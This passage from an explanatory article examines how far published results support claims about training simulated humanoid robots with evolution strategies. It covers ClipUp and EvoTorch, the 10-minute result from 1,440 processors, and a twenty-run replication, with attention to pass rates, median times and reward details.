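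The result is a pass either way. The alive bonus only adds points, so a policy that scores 3500 without it would score higher with it. A policy that reached 3500 under a shorter episode cap would normally gain more points if the episode continued. The uncertainty matters for estimating how fast the robots moved and for comparing the scores with those in other papers.

### What the ten runs support

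The strongest claim the data support covers one method with one group of settings. After about a billion steps of training on short episodes without the alive bonus, at least half of the ten runs produced policies that score above 3500 on what is almost certainly the full-length task.

Toklu and colleagues ran only ClipUp on PyBullet, so the experiment does not show that ClipUp was responsible for the result. On MuJoCo, they compared it with Adam, a widely used rule for updating neural networks, and with a version without clipping. Adam might have done as well on PyBullet, and so might the unclipped version, which had no badly failing runs on MuJoCo once the researchers lowered its step size.

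Toklu and colleagues did little tuning by the standards of the field. They adjusted one setting, the maximum size of an update, and derived several others from it by fixed rules. For the PyBullet Humanoid they set the maximum to 0.15, ten times the value for the MuJoCo Humanoid. They did not report how many values they tried, or whether the ten runs in the chart used new seeds. If they chose the value from these same runs, the results in the chart would be somewhat inflated.

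The same group, including all three researchers from the 2020 paper, later repeated the experiment in *EvoTorch* (Toklu, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023), which presents a new software library. They trained the PyBullet Humanoid five times with the 2020 settings but a different network, which has a memory of earlier steps. They wrote that the method could solve the task with "a competitive cumulative reward", but did not name a threshold or a training time.

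This repetition adds some confidence, because the settings still worked after the researchers rewrote the code and changed the network. It is weaker as a test of reliability, because the true pass rate could be as low as 57% even if all five runs passed, and nobody outside the original group took part. The 2023 chart also shades one standard deviation around the mean instead of the full range, so it no longer shows the worst run. The line marks the median while the band is centred on the mean, so a line near the top of the band means that a few runs did much worse than the rest, which is a clue that they failed.

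The 2023 team also repeated the MuJoCo Humanoid experiment 30 times and found performance consistent with the 2020 paper's results. They used version 4 of the task, on which a score of 6000 is slightly easier to reach.

### Ten minutes on 1,440 processors

Salimans and colleagues wanted to show that their method, evolution strategies, could use a very large number of processors. Like the 2020 paper's method, it tests many altered copies of a policy. The copies can run on separate machines, which need to exchange only a single number for each episode, the return. Salimans and colleagues chose the MuJoCo Humanoid because it was among the hardest control tasks that existing methods could solve, and those methods needed about a day.

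Their chart plots the time to reach a score of 6000 against the number of processors. They repeated the experiments seven times and reported the median. One machine with 18 processors needed about 11 hours, and 80 machines with 1,440 processors needed 10 minutes. Training was about 66 times faster with 80 times as much hardware. Perfect scaling would have cut the time to a little over 8 minutes.

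The speed came from the hardware. Salimans and colleagues described their training time of 11 hours on one machine as comparable to that of other reinforcement-learning methods. On the MuJoCo tasks where they compared data use with TRPO, their method needed up to about eight times as many simulation steps. The 10-minute figure also excludes the time spent choosing settings, which they limited by using the same settings for all their MuJoCo tasks, apart from one yes-or-no choice.

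### What a median time leaves out

The median of seven times is the fourth fastest, and it does not depend on how slow the three slowest are. If seven runs take 6, 8, 9, 10, 14, 30 and 60 minutes, the median is 10 minutes and the mean is almost 20. If the last three runs never learn to walk, the mean is undefined, but the median is still 10 minutes, as long as the researcher counts failed runs as slower than successful ones.

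If the researcher drops the failures instead, only the times 6, 8, 9 and 10 remain, and the median falls to 8.5 minutes. A method that fails in three of seven runs would then look faster than one that always succeeds eventually. Salimans and colleagues did not say whether any run failed or how they would have treated a failure. If all seven runs count, at least four reached 6000 within about 10 minutes. That result by itself is compatible with a success rate of anywhere from 25% to 84% within that time.

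Someone who plans to train a humanoid once also needs to know how long the slow runs take, since half of all runs take longer than the median. In Mania and colleagues' hundred runs of a related method on 48 processors, the median was 21 minutes, but a quarter of the runs needed more than 45. The median of seven runs from that distribution would fall between 13 and 45 minutes about 86% of the time. Run times for Salimans and colleagues' method may vary less or more. Reporting the fastest and slowest of their seven times would have helped, because the true median lies between the extremes of seven independent runs about 98% of the time.

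This calculation requires seven different seeds, which the paper does not confirm. If the repeats all used the same seed, differences between them would mostly reflect how busy the rented computers were.

Salimans and colleagues also did not specify which returns they averaged to get 6000, or over how many episodes. Each iteration of their method produces thousands of returns from altered copies of the policy, in addition to any from tests of the policy itself. They measured the time only until the score first reached the threshold, so the result does not show whether it stayed above 6000. The paper has no learning curve or final score for the Humanoid, and its detailed comparison with TRPO covers six other tasks.

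The data therefore show that a typical run with 1,440 processors first reached a score of 6000 in about 10 minutes, but they do not show how often the method succeeds.

### A replica with twenty runs

Jackson and Channon, in *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, replicated Salimans and colleagues' method and tested it on version 1 of the MuJoCo Humanoid. They ran it 20 times with the standard reward, for 600 iterations per run, and capped episodes at 1000 steps. Each set of 20 runs took about three days on 40 processors.

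The replica could produce gaits that passed the task, and at least half of the runs ended with a robot that stayed upright for the full episode. Jackson and Channon measured speed, distance and time on the feet instead of the time to reach a score of 6000, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the reported 10 minutes. It does give a better idea of what a pass looks like, since many of the robots shuffled, sliding along the floor with small foot movements.

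They then changed the reward to see whether the same method could do better. In one set of runs they cut the torque penalty to a quarter from step 500 onward. In another they ended the episode whenever the torso leaned too far from the midpoint between the feet. Each change more than doubled the median speed and distance. A report that gave only "solved" as the result could have missed this improvement, because the method could already solve the task before the changes.

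Jackson and Channon also tested the finished policies with random noise added to their motor commands. At a moderate noise level, policies trained with both changes had at least twice the median speed, distance and time upright of policies trained with the standard reward. The task's ordinary score would not have shown how fragile the standard policies were.

The replica also raised doubt about the size of the original network. Salimans and colleagues described two layers of 64 units for their comparison with TRPO, but according to Jackson and Channon, the settings file in the released code has two layers of 256. For the Humanoid, the smaller network has about 29,000 parameters and the larger one about 167,000. Jackson and Channon wrote that they used the larger layers, yet they put the total at about 30,000, which fits the smaller ones. Anyone repeating the 10-minute experiment would have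 to find out which network it used.

### Six minutes on one graphics card

The 2023 *EvoTorch* paper reports a result that seems to beat the 10 minutes. Toklu and colleagues trained the humanoid from Brax, Google's simulator, 30 times on a single graphics card, and the median score reached 6000 in less than 6 minutes. They stated that they had borrowed the threshold from MuJoCo and qualified it with "if we accept 6000".

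The two times are not comparable, because Brax has its own humanoid task. The 2023 policies reached about 10,000 after 100 iterations, so they would pass the MuJoCo threshold but fall short of the 12,000 that the Brax paper suggested.

The researchers also replaced the alive bonus during training, so that it would matter only once the robots could already walk. The new bonus was zero for the first 400 steps, then rose steadily to 10 points per step at step 700 and stayed there. A robot that stands still for 1000 steps collects about 4500 points under this schedule and 5000 under the standard bonus. A robot that falls at step 600 collects about 670 points instead of 3000. Toklu and colleagues did not state which bonus the plotted scores include, so a reader cannot tell exactly what kind of walk a score of 6000 represents.
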